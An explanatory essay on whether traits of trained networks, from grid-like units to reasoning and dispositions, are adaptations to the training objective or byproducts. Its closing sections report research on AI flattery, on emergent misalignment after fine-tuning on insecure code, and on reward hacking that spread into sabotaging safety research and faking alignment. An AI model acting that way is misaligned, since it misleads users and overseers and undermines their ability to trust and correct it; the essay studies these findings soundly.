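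Whether grids appeared depended on the form of the answer the networks had to give. None appeared when the networks had to output plain coordinates, or activate a set of output units that each responded around one location. Grids appeared when each output unit also had to be suppressed in a ring around its location, and its response had to follow a particular mathematical shape. This target did not make the networks navigate any better, and the researchers' choice of its width determined the spacing of the grid. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units several preferred locations and a variety of widths, as the corresponding cells in the brain have, the networks navigated equally well and the grids disappeared.

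Even suitable targets did not produce grids reliably. The published papers described a slightly different formula from the one in their code. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks in a close search of targets of the described type. Only one scored better than the networks trained with the formula in the code, and when they repeated that run twice with only the seed changed, both networks scored poorly.

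The researchers who made the original claim defended it, and *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) answers their defence. The defenders said that their theory already explained which targets lead to grids, and that grids were robust to changes in the target's width. They also published new code in which simple targets, without the suppressed ring, produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the robustness held over the range the defenders had tested, 11 to 13 centimetres, but not over the wider range of 8 to 20. The new code switched off a random half of the relevant units during training. When a smaller share was switched off, the lattices vanished but the networks still navigated.

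Schaeffer and colleagues' best argument uses a result from the defenders, who had shown that a simple network with no information about movement can also develop grids if it has to reproduce the same special targets. Such a network cannot be doing path integration. The theory therefore explains how a pattern in the targets becomes a pattern in the units, which does not require navigation.

Another argument for the original claim was that one of these networks predicted recordings from mouse brains almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that networks with more varied activity predict such recordings well regardless of what they compute, because a regression can combine more distinct patterns of activity. Their evidence was preliminary, though two other groups found a similar relationship in vision and hearing.

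The dispute has shown that learning path integration is not enough to produce grid cells. It has not shown that grid cells in the brain are useless for path integration, or that they arose for some other reason. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, conclude only that the grids in brains and in these networks probably have different origins. Theorists now tend to look for further requirements that would make a grid the best solution. In 2022 Schaeffer and colleagues suggested several, including an error-correcting code that can represent a very large number of positions. In the same year, Xu and colleagues obtained lattices from simple targets by adding a distance-preserving term to the loss.

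A reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a survey of theories about grid cells, warns that adjusting both the proposed function and the biological constraints until grid cells appear tests neither. A researcher can instead assume realistic constraints and ask whether the function yields grid cells, or assume the function and ask which constraints are needed. Gould and Lewontin raised much the same objection to adaptive stories.

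The objective was enough to predict that every network that navigated well would contain information about its position. Schaeffer and colleagues accept predictions of this kind. In their example, any system that can find ripe apples in photographs will have some internal representation of round red objects. An objective-first explanation is less safe for the pattern in which individual units represent such information, because the task constrains that pattern much less.

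### Vestiges, and what a finished model conceals

Some features may be left over from an earlier stage of training. Saphra argues in The Gradient that a language model early in training differs so much from the same model later on that we should expect vestiges, like the human tailbone. Researchers who study only the finished model, a habit she calls "interpretability creationism", could easily mistake these vestiges for essential parts.

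In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra gives the example of image-classifier neurons that respond to only one class. The classifier gets better if researchers prevent these neurons from forming during training, which is strong evidence that it doesn't need them. Saphra suggests that they might be vestigial, but a vestige must once have been useful, and the experiment doesn't show that these neurons ever were. Researchers could find out only by removing them at earlier checkpoints.

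A better-documented kind of leftover appears in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, which follows features through 32 checkpoints of two open models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features, which respond to particular tokens, were already present in the random starting weights. They suddenly weakened and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Because they existed before training, their effect on the loss cannot explain why they arose, though it might explain why they lasted as long as they did. Most of the features that training produced persisted through the majority of the checkpoints, but their directions turned by almost a right angle around step 1,000. A researcher who looks for a feature's final direction in early checkpoints may therefore miss the feature.

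The order of learning can also affect how strongly a network represents a feature. In 2024, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to compute several features that were equally important for the task. The networks learned all of them equally well, but represented the simpler and earlier-learned features more strongly. The strength of a feature in the activations is therefore a poor guide to its importance for the task.

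Ablation does not solve these problems, because a network can come to depend on a part that does nothing useful. For example, a component that once helped may end up only adding 3 to some internal number, and another component may later learn to subtract 3. Together they have no effect, but removing only the first makes the number wrong by 3, and performance drops. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes this possibility and its opposite, in which removing a feature from the finished model may do no harm even though the model could not have reached its final state without it, much as builders remove scaffolding from a finished arch.

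Saphra's main example is a study, led by Angelica Chen, of masked language models, which fill in missing words. Some attention heads in these models link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. Evidence from finished models about whether this pattern matters was contradictory. Earlier researchers had found that removing such heads did more damage than removing others, but across 25 models trained with different seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate significantly with the loss or with performance on a grammar test.

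About 20,000 steps into training, the pattern appeared abruptly as the loss fell steeply, and scores on the grammar test jumped immediately afterwards. When the researchers changed the training to suppress the pattern, the models remained poor at grammar throughout. Encouraging the pattern made both it and the grammatical ability appear earlier. The pattern therefore contributed to the ability rather than merely accompanying it. Encouraging it did not improve the models in the long run, but suppressing it briefly at the very start of training did, so a feature that is necessary for a skill can still be harmful if it forms too soon.

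Biderman and colleagues want this sort of work to become routine. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, change a run that is going wrong, and finally design training that reliably produces what they want. They add that success at these tasks does not guarantee understanding, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs without knowing what causes it.

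### Telling an adaptation from a byproduct

These cases suggest a procedure for testing whether a feature exists because of its own effect on the loss, starting with the experiments that need the fewest resources.

1. *Remove the feature from the finished model.* If performance drops, the model now depends on the feature in some way. This leaves open whether the feature does useful work or other parts have merely adjusted to it, and in either case it says nothing about the feature's origin. If nothing changes, the feature may still have been useful earlier, or other parts may do the same job.

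2. *Repeat the measurement and the removal at successive checkpoints.* This shows whether the feature came before or after the ability it supposedly supports, and whether it ever mattered more than it does now. It can rule out some stories, since a feature that appears after an ability cannot have produced it. The right order is only suggestive, because some third change may have caused both. Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide the order altogether.

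3. *Train again with new seeds.* A feature that appears in only some of the runs is not necessary for whatever all of them can do. If its strength varies, researchers can check whether the ability varies with it, although the variation may be too small to reveal a real connection, as with the 25 language models. A feature that appears every time might be there because the objective rewards it or because the architecture forces it, and more seeds will not separate these.

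4. *Change the data, the targets or the architecture.* This can separate them. Attention sinks almost disappeared when the weights no longer had to add up to one, and grids disappeared when the targets changed, while the networks went on doing their tasks. Such a result identifies something the feature depends on. But any change of this kind alters the rest of training too, so it is best to try several changes that have little in common apart from the suspected cause.

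5. *Intervene on the feature during training.* Suppressing it, as Chen and colleagues did, shows whether the network can acquire the ability without it. If the network can, the feature was dispensable, but it may still have been an adaptation, like the second weight in the model with two inputs that always agree.

To find out why a feature formed in a particular run, researchers have to trace the parts of the training signal that built it, as Rofin and colleagues did for the Othello board. Biderman and colleagues similarly distinguish between what would happen if one trained again on different examples and how each example contributed to a particular model. Reruns answer only the first question. Even if nearly every rerun could succeed without a feature, the loss may fully explain why one model has it.

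## What the training objective says about capabilities

The grid-cell dispute showed how hard it is to predict individual features from a training objective. Researchers have had more success predicting which tasks a model will find easy or hard. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) recommend predicting a system's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it developed to solve, as biologists do with animals. For example, Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, so we would expect them to have good spatial memory. In tests of this, they did better than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on hidden seeds.

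Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained this way would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and better when the correct answer was a probable string of words. They expected this even for tasks a person could do mechanically. They also cite Gould and Lewontin as a reminder that explanations of this kind can be incomplete or misleading.

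### Ciphers and probable answers

One task was to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on online forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. To decode a rot-13 message, one moves every letter back 13 places, and the procedure is the same whether the message is likely or absurd.

It does make a difference to a model that decodes imperfectly. By Bayes' theorem,

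P(message | cipher text) is proportional to P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

where P(cipher text | message) measures how well a candidate message fits the letters and P(message) is how probable it is as English. For a perfect decoder, only the right message fits at all, so its probability as English is irrelevant. But suppose the right message fits twenty times as well as a wrong one, while the wrong one is a hundred times as probable. The model will then favour the wrong message by five to one. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models actually carry out this calculation, only that their errors should look as if they did.

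"Embers of Autoregression" (2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, decoded 51 per cent of rot-13 messages when the decoded text was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable one such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

How common a task is had an even larger effect. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. It scored above 3 per cent only on the three shifts most common on the web. GPT-4 also put 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. For numbers, where neither order is much more common, it scored 82 per cent in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order.

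Like Darwin's prediction about the moth, these predictions were specific and could have failed. But they depended only partly on the objective. Any system that learns from examples tends to do better with more of them, whatever its objective, so the advantage of common tasks is little evidence about the effect of next-word prediction in particular. The effect of probable answers is more closely tied to that objective. McCoy and colleagues also count the training text and the architecture as parts of the problem a model has to solve. Someone who knew the objective but not which ciphers people write about could not have predicted which shifts GPT-4 would manage.

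Reasoning models provided a further test, because their developers also train them to reach correct answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tasks with a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. How common a task was mattered much less than before. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76 per cent of the time and from the second letters 3 per cent of the time, while o1 scored 100 and 99.9 per cent. However, o1 wrote far more hidden reasoning for the second-letter version, and it again did better with alphabetical order when the sorting tasks were harder.

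Later results suggest the gap between common and rare ciphers has nearly closed. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, report that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, decoded 98.4 per cent of words across all 25 shifts at its highest effort setting. They used only highly probable strings of letters, so improbable answers may still be harder. Familiar wording still matters in some areas. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that recent models behaved differently on probability questions that resembled their training data than on reworded questions with the same structure.

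McCoy and colleagues think the o1 results support their approach, because training for reasoning explains the higher scores and pretraining explains the remaining sensitivity to probability. But an explanation that draws on two objectives could have fitted almost any score between GPT-4's and a perfect one. Gould and Lewontin complained about this kind of flexibility. A stricter test would be to vary the amount of each kind of training and predict how far the sensitivity falls.

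### The geometry of belief states

A more precise prediction concerns how a model's activations are arranged. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started from the mathematics of the best possible predictor. They generated training text with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move.

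A simple example emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three states the source is in, but can assign a probability to each. This set of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*. After each token x, the observer updates it by

new probability of state j = sum over states i of (old probability of i) × P(x and a move to j, starting from i) / P(x)

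where P(x) is the total probability that the observer gave to x. An observer who has just joined and sees "01" can be sure that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the observer should give 0 and 1 equal chances, although the belief states are different. They lead to different forecasts for the token after next, which must be 0 after "01" but is 1 three times out of four after "10".

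If a source has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. For a source called Mess3, the possible points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that a linear map would recover this fractal from the activations of a transformer trained only to predict Mess3's next token. They found the fractal in a plane within the 64-dimensional activations, and it emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the pairing between inputs and belief states, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

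Mess3 cannot show that the model goes beyond predicting the next token, because its belief states are a linear function of the next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a source that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between belief states closely matched distances between activations (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), while distances between next-token probabilities matched them poorly (0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from all the layers to recover the belief states. They had expected that the last layer might lose some distinctions, since it only has to predict the next token.

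This is probably the best evidence that we can infer what is inside a model from its training objective, because the theory predicted a strange shape before anyone looked for it. But the theory only shows what information an observer needs for optimal prediction. It doesn't show that a transformer has to store that information at every position, since attention could let later positions recompute it from the earlier tokens. Pre-caching or circuit sharing might explain why the model stores it anyway, but these experiments don't distinguish between them.

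Ordinary language has no known list of hidden states, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added a hidden variable to it. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activations, at each token, along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same but sometimes changed to a neighbour. A small transformer trained only on the resulting text tracked which direction was active. A probe of this transformer identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer who knew everything about the writing model.

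The probe's estimates of the ideal observer's beliefs reached an R² of 0.49. The same test gave 0.41 for a model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven directions. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the direction in recent words, and only a small part seems to reflect knowledge of the ring.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

*In-context learning* is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations continues the pattern. Nobody explicitly trained large language models to do this, so the ability looks like a byproduct.

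Chan and colleagues tested what in-context learning depends on in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). The ability emerged when the training data contained many rare items and when items were clustered rather than evenly spread. It was stronger when an item's meaning could change from one sequence to another. Natural language has all these properties. For example, a minor character's name may occur fifty times in one story and almost nowhere else. Memorising facts about that character hardly lowers the loss on other text, but using earlier details from the story lowers the loss repeatedly. Architecture also mattered, since the same kind of data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time.

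Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh and colleagues trained models for much longer in the same setting and found that in-context learning peaked and then faded. The models increasingly relied on associations stored in their weights while the training loss kept falling. This happened even when every sequence contained an example from which the model could work out the answer.

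*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) offers a simple theory of why in-context learning rises and then falls during training. A model tends to learn from the context when it has seen an item too rarely to memorise it. As training continues, the model sees even these rare items often enough to memorise them, and it relies on memory instead.

In these experiments, in-context learning looks like an adaptation, because it appears when the training data make it useful and fades when another solution becomes better. But whether a finished model has the ability depends on when the developers stop training, which the objective doesn't specify. The ability should be less likely to fade in language models, because their training data keep introducing new names, arguments and documents.

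Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found the ability in six recent open models, on material that is unlikely to have been in their training text. They filled each prompt with 20,000 letters, such as F, Q and V, from one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear probes then recovered the correct belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that carried the belief state with an unrelated one, predictions became much worse, so the models were using it. (They had chosen sources that the models could predict well, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this works.)

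Pretraining rewarded these models for using the text so far to infer what kind of text it was, so in-context learning is best described as an adaptation to predicting varied text. Its use on strings of random letters, or on a user's translation examples, is best described as an exaptation, because pretraining cannot have rewarded the models for predicting sources that did not yet exist.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning or draws it out

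Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If it mostly draws on abilities acquired in pretraining, reasoning is an exaptation, a trait put to a use it was not originally selected for.

To separate the two, researchers often use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

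pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems. Reinforcement learning then raises that chance to 90 per cent on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5 to 54 per cent. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model solves about 99 per cent of the problems and the retrained model only 60 per cent. Training has made the model far more useful without enabling it to solve any new problems.

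In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues asked which of these happens in practice. They concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time produced no fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and that the trained models stayed within the limits of the models they started from. They did not think reinforcement learning must always be limited in this way, and suggested that the methods might explore too few of the possible answers or give models too few chances to act and learn from the results over several turns.

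Later papers disagree about how firm the limit is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) takes a middle position. The researchers found that a short period of training mainly taught the model to format its answers. They then continued training for 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped, and accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent even when answers were scored without regard to formatting. They call this a modest gain in reasoning, but conclude that training mostly raised the probability of solutions the original model could already produce.

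*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) suggests that next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for sticking to one strategy over many steps, whereas a reward for the final answer may. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen and stabilise existing patterns. However, most of the reasoning models in the study had learned by imitating another model's worked answers, so the results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

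Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a solution to be "already there". A language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained one would eventually write any proof. The question only makes sense for a limited number of attempts. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a pretrained model gets each one right one time in ten. It will solve the problem once in ten billion attempts, on average. If training on single steps raises the chance for each to 90 per cent, the model will solve the problem about 35 per cent of the time. The pretrained model could sometimes get each step right, but it had no practical ability to complete all ten.

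The example also shows why a curriculum could help. If a model never solves a hard problem, it gets no reward to learn from, but practicing on easier problems first can make it capable of solving harder ones.

Both sides may therefore be partly right. Reasoning may be an exaptation that reinforcement learning makes reliable through secondary adaptations. The pretrained model's ability to reason may not be an accident, since some developers, including those of Olmo 3, deliberately put worked reasoning into the text used later in pretraining.

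### The argument that models only predict tokens

Some people infer from the objective that language models cannot really reason at all. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. Training therefore selects for next-token prediction and nothing else.
3. A system can do only what it was selected to do.
4. So a language model only predicts tokens, and its apparent reasoning is just text that looks like reasoning.

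The description of training leaves out reinforcement learning, during which the tokens a model writes are not forecasts of any existing text.

Even for a model that has only been pretrained, the claim about selection is ambiguous. The loss measures only the accuracy of predictions, but training can also favour anything that improves them. Natural selection likewise favours reproductive success, and it produced eyes because seeing helped animals reproduce. Shai and colleagues' models learned to update beliefs about a hidden source because this helped them predict its output. It would be odd to say that these models track the source instead of predicting tokens.

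A system can do things it was not selected to do. Selection explains why a capacity exists, but the system's physical or computational structure determines what else it can do. In Gould's example, a factory computer bought to issue paychecks could also play tic-tac-toe. Balcells and colleagues' models can track sources that were designed only after the models' training ended.

A language model does produce its output one token at a time, which is partly why the conclusion sounds plausible. But this describes only the form of the output. Similarly, we can describe a chess player's game as a series of moves without explaining how the player chose them.

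*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) makes a more technical version of the argument. It describes a language model as a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state, and concludes that "reasoning" belongs strictly to the format of the output and not to the logic of the system. But the state includes all the text the model can draw on, which may contain a long calculation. A computer running a proof-checking program is also a Markov process if its state includes everything in memory. The description is true, but we can't tell from it whether the steps follow any logic.

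The same paper asks whether language models are logical and systematic, a question that experiments can help answer. GPT-4 could shift letters by 1 or 3 but not by 2, which is good evidence that it had not learned a general method for shift ciphers. But McCoy and colleagues explicitly claim only that some tasks are harder for a model, not that it cannot do them. That caution was sensible, because o3-mini scored nearly perfectly on the same kind of cipher.

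The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives a more careful argument in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). His working hypothesis is that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the intermediate text merely makes a good answer more likely. In one experiment, his laboratory replaced a model's correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal task did not get worse. Other researchers found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps written by several open models had little causal effect on the models' answers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that earlier critical results from Apple reflected a training quirk absent from GPT-5.5 and later models.

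These experiments are good evidence that the written steps may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but they don't show that the model merely retrieves it. Kambhampati also argues that the way language models are trained makes guessing a solution much easier for them than describing the steps that lead to it. That is an inference from the training objective to a mechanism, and it needs the same sort of test as any other adaptive story.

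### Byproducts and the Riemann hypothesis

A capability can be real and reliable even if it is a byproduct. A light bulb's heat is a byproduct, but the bulb produces it every time someone switches it on. Capabilities that training selected for can also be fragile. Training rewarded the CoinRun agents for getting the coin, but they ran past it when it was somewhere new. A capability's reliability depends on its mechanism and on the conditions in which people use it.

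The origin of a capability can still suggest where it may fail. McCoy and colleagues give the example of human back pain. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, which helps explain why people, who walk on two, tend to have bad backs. People really can walk upright, but the origin of their body plan gives a doctor good reason to examine the spine.

The most striking case is currently in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its estimated value. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion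 late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

Many developers train models directly for mathematics as well as pretraining them on next-token prediction, so the pretraining objective alone doesn't make Claude's ability to write research proofs a byproduct. Quanta Magazine points out that proofs and computer programs are convenient for training because a computer can check whether they work. Training that rewards valid proofs selects for proving theorems, whereas a model rewarded only for final answers might write research proofs as an extension of that skill. One can't tell from a finished proof which kind of training produced it, so to classify Claude's ability, one would need to know how much of its training rewarded correct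 mathematics, and whether it rewarded complete proofs or only final answers.

The proof would be valid even if Claude had arrived at each line by something like approximate retrieval. Claude could not have retrieved the whole proof from its training text, because nobody had found one. But Lean checked only this proof, not Claude's mathematical judgment in general, so readers still have to test the model's unchecked arguments. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest taking particular care where the correct statement is unusual and a more familiar one would be wrong.

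## Whether dispositions of trained models are byproducts

Developers can't test a model in every situation it will meet, so knowing where a disposition came from helps them predict how the model will behave. Training may have rewarded the disposition itself. The disposition may have come along with something else that training rewarded, as vulnerability to disease spread among zebras selected for speed. Or the model may have picked it up from the pretraining text and kept it through later training.

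Even a tendency left over from pretraining may be an adaptation to the pretraining objective. A model that can imitate rude people is better at predicting what they write, so rudeness may have lowered the pretraining loss even if it is unwanted in an assistant. A tendency can also come from both stages of training, since reinforcement learning may strengthen a habit from pretraining.

As with features, experimenters can often tell where a disposition came from by changing the training or testing earlier checkpoints. For example, a side effect of a rewarded behaviour should disappear when the link between them is broken, even if the model still shows that behaviour.

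### Flattery as a rewarded tendency

Flattering users is the clearest case of a tendency that training rewards directly. When people compare two answers, some prefer the one that praises them or agrees with them, and the reward model that learns to predict their choices picks up that preference. Even a slight preference can produce a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 per cent of the time. A reward model of the usual kind then gives flattery a bonus of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty satisfies

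new odds of flattering = old odds × exp(bonus / β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer increase by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that flattered in 10 per cent of its answers will flatter in about 45 per cent, even if none of the raters wanted such a model.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The update changed several things at once, so it did not isolate the effect of the new reward. But a developer can check this kind of explanation by giving the reward model a flattering and a plain version of the same answer and comparing the scores. The objective-first reading works well here because developers can measure the reward for flattery.

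### Insecure code and unrelated questions

A side effect is harder to recognise. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers did not intend. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

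The researchers trained other models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

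The training data contained no answers about Nazis or medicine, so no training step can have favoured such answers for their own sake. In Sober's terms, there was selection of the broad misbehaviour but not for it. The teaching dataset helps narrow down what the selection was for. Its answers contained the same insecure code, so the code alone cannot explain the difference in behaviour.

Bayes' theorem suggests why training a model to write insecure code might make it more malicious when nobody asked for the insecure code, but not when the user requested it. Suppose one assistant in a thousand is malicious. A malicious assistant adds a security hole to its code 90 per cent of the time, and a decent one does so 1 per cent of the time through carelessness. After one unrequested insecure answer, the probability that the assistant is malicious is about 8 per cent, and after two it is about 89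 per cent. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would probably supply it, so the probability stays at one in a thousand however many examples there are. Gradient descent does not perform this calculation. But pretraining teaches a model which kinds of people write which kinds of text, so making the model more like a malicious character may be an easy way to make unrequested security holes more likely.

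This case resembles the model with two inputs that always agree. Fine-tuning could have lowered the loss by changing only how the model writes Python or by changing its character overall, and the training data did not distinguish between the two. How much each contributed depended on the model Betley and colleagues started with.

### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

The control with a teaching purpose was less clear-cut than it first appeared. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and also asked the test questions in prompts that resembled the training data. For the teaching dataset, the prompt said that the user was preparing materials for a class. They also trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, and tested those models by asking for the answer as a Python string.

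| Training data for GPT-4.1 | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Near zero | Near zero |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary answers | About 2% or less | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary answers | About 2% or less | 43.3% |

Only 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned after it was trained on the teaching dataset, even with the class prompt, so the result does not hold for every model. Where it does hold, the model learned to misbehave despite the stated purpose, which seems to have tied the misbehaviour to a context.

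The context that triggers misalignment can be arbitrary. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that contained poison only when the dish contained fish. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

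An explanation of emergent misalignment therefore has to account for when the model acts maliciously as well as for the malicious character itself. If ordinary answers make up most of the data, a model that was malicious everywhere would predict them badly. A model that was malicious only where the cues match the insecure code would have a lower loss. The training objective thus explains why the malice depends on context, but not why it extends from code to questions about history or money.

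### Personas and the model's starting point

Other kinds of training data can produce the same effect as insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, which fits a deceptive character better than an incompetent one. The researchers also found features inside the model that correspond to such characters and influence how misaligned it becomes.

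*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) repeated the experiment on OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. At first, more than 95 per cent of the model's answers to 44 test questions were aligned. After it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, over 40 per cent were misaligned. The model gave the most misaligned answers to questions about safety and harm, but it also gave some to questions about everyday relationships and its worldview.

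If fine-tuning brings out characters the model has already learned, the model's state before fine-tuning should help predict the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen 2.5 models on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. These activations predicted part of the variation in how aligned the models' answers were after fine-tuning, with an R² between 0.22 and 0.52. The starting model therefore matters, but much of the variation remains unexplained, and the correlation does not show that a persona is the cause.

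Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) generalises the idea. It describes a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the model behaves. Pretraining supplies many possible characters, and later training selects and refines one. On this account, many of an assistant's dispositions come from pretraining, but the fine-tuning data determine which ones appear. Anthropic is unsure how complete the account is, and whether it will still hold as developers make later training longer and more intensive.

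*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes" safety alignment. The bad behaviour would then be what is left after the earlier safety training wears off. The secure-code control counts against a simple version of this, because fine-tuning on secure code is just as narrow and did not produce the bad behaviour. The erosion would have to depend on what the new examples contain.

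### Cheating on tests and other misconduct

In Betley and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to copy bad answers that someone had written, but in reinforcement learning a model can discover bad behaviour for itself. One example is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without doing the task, such as by ending a program before tests can expose its errors.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about possible cheats, either in extra training documents or in the prompt, and then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. The models learned to cheat. They also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims, although the researchers had rewarded none of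 this.

The researchers then repeated the training with a system prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The models still learned to cheat, but this mostly did not lead to other misconduct. Both versions of the training rewarded the same behaviour, so the reward alone does not explain why the resulting dispositions differed. The wider misconduct was a side effect of learning to cheat in a context where cheating counted as bad.

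In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those whose prompt permitted cheating ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to cheat.

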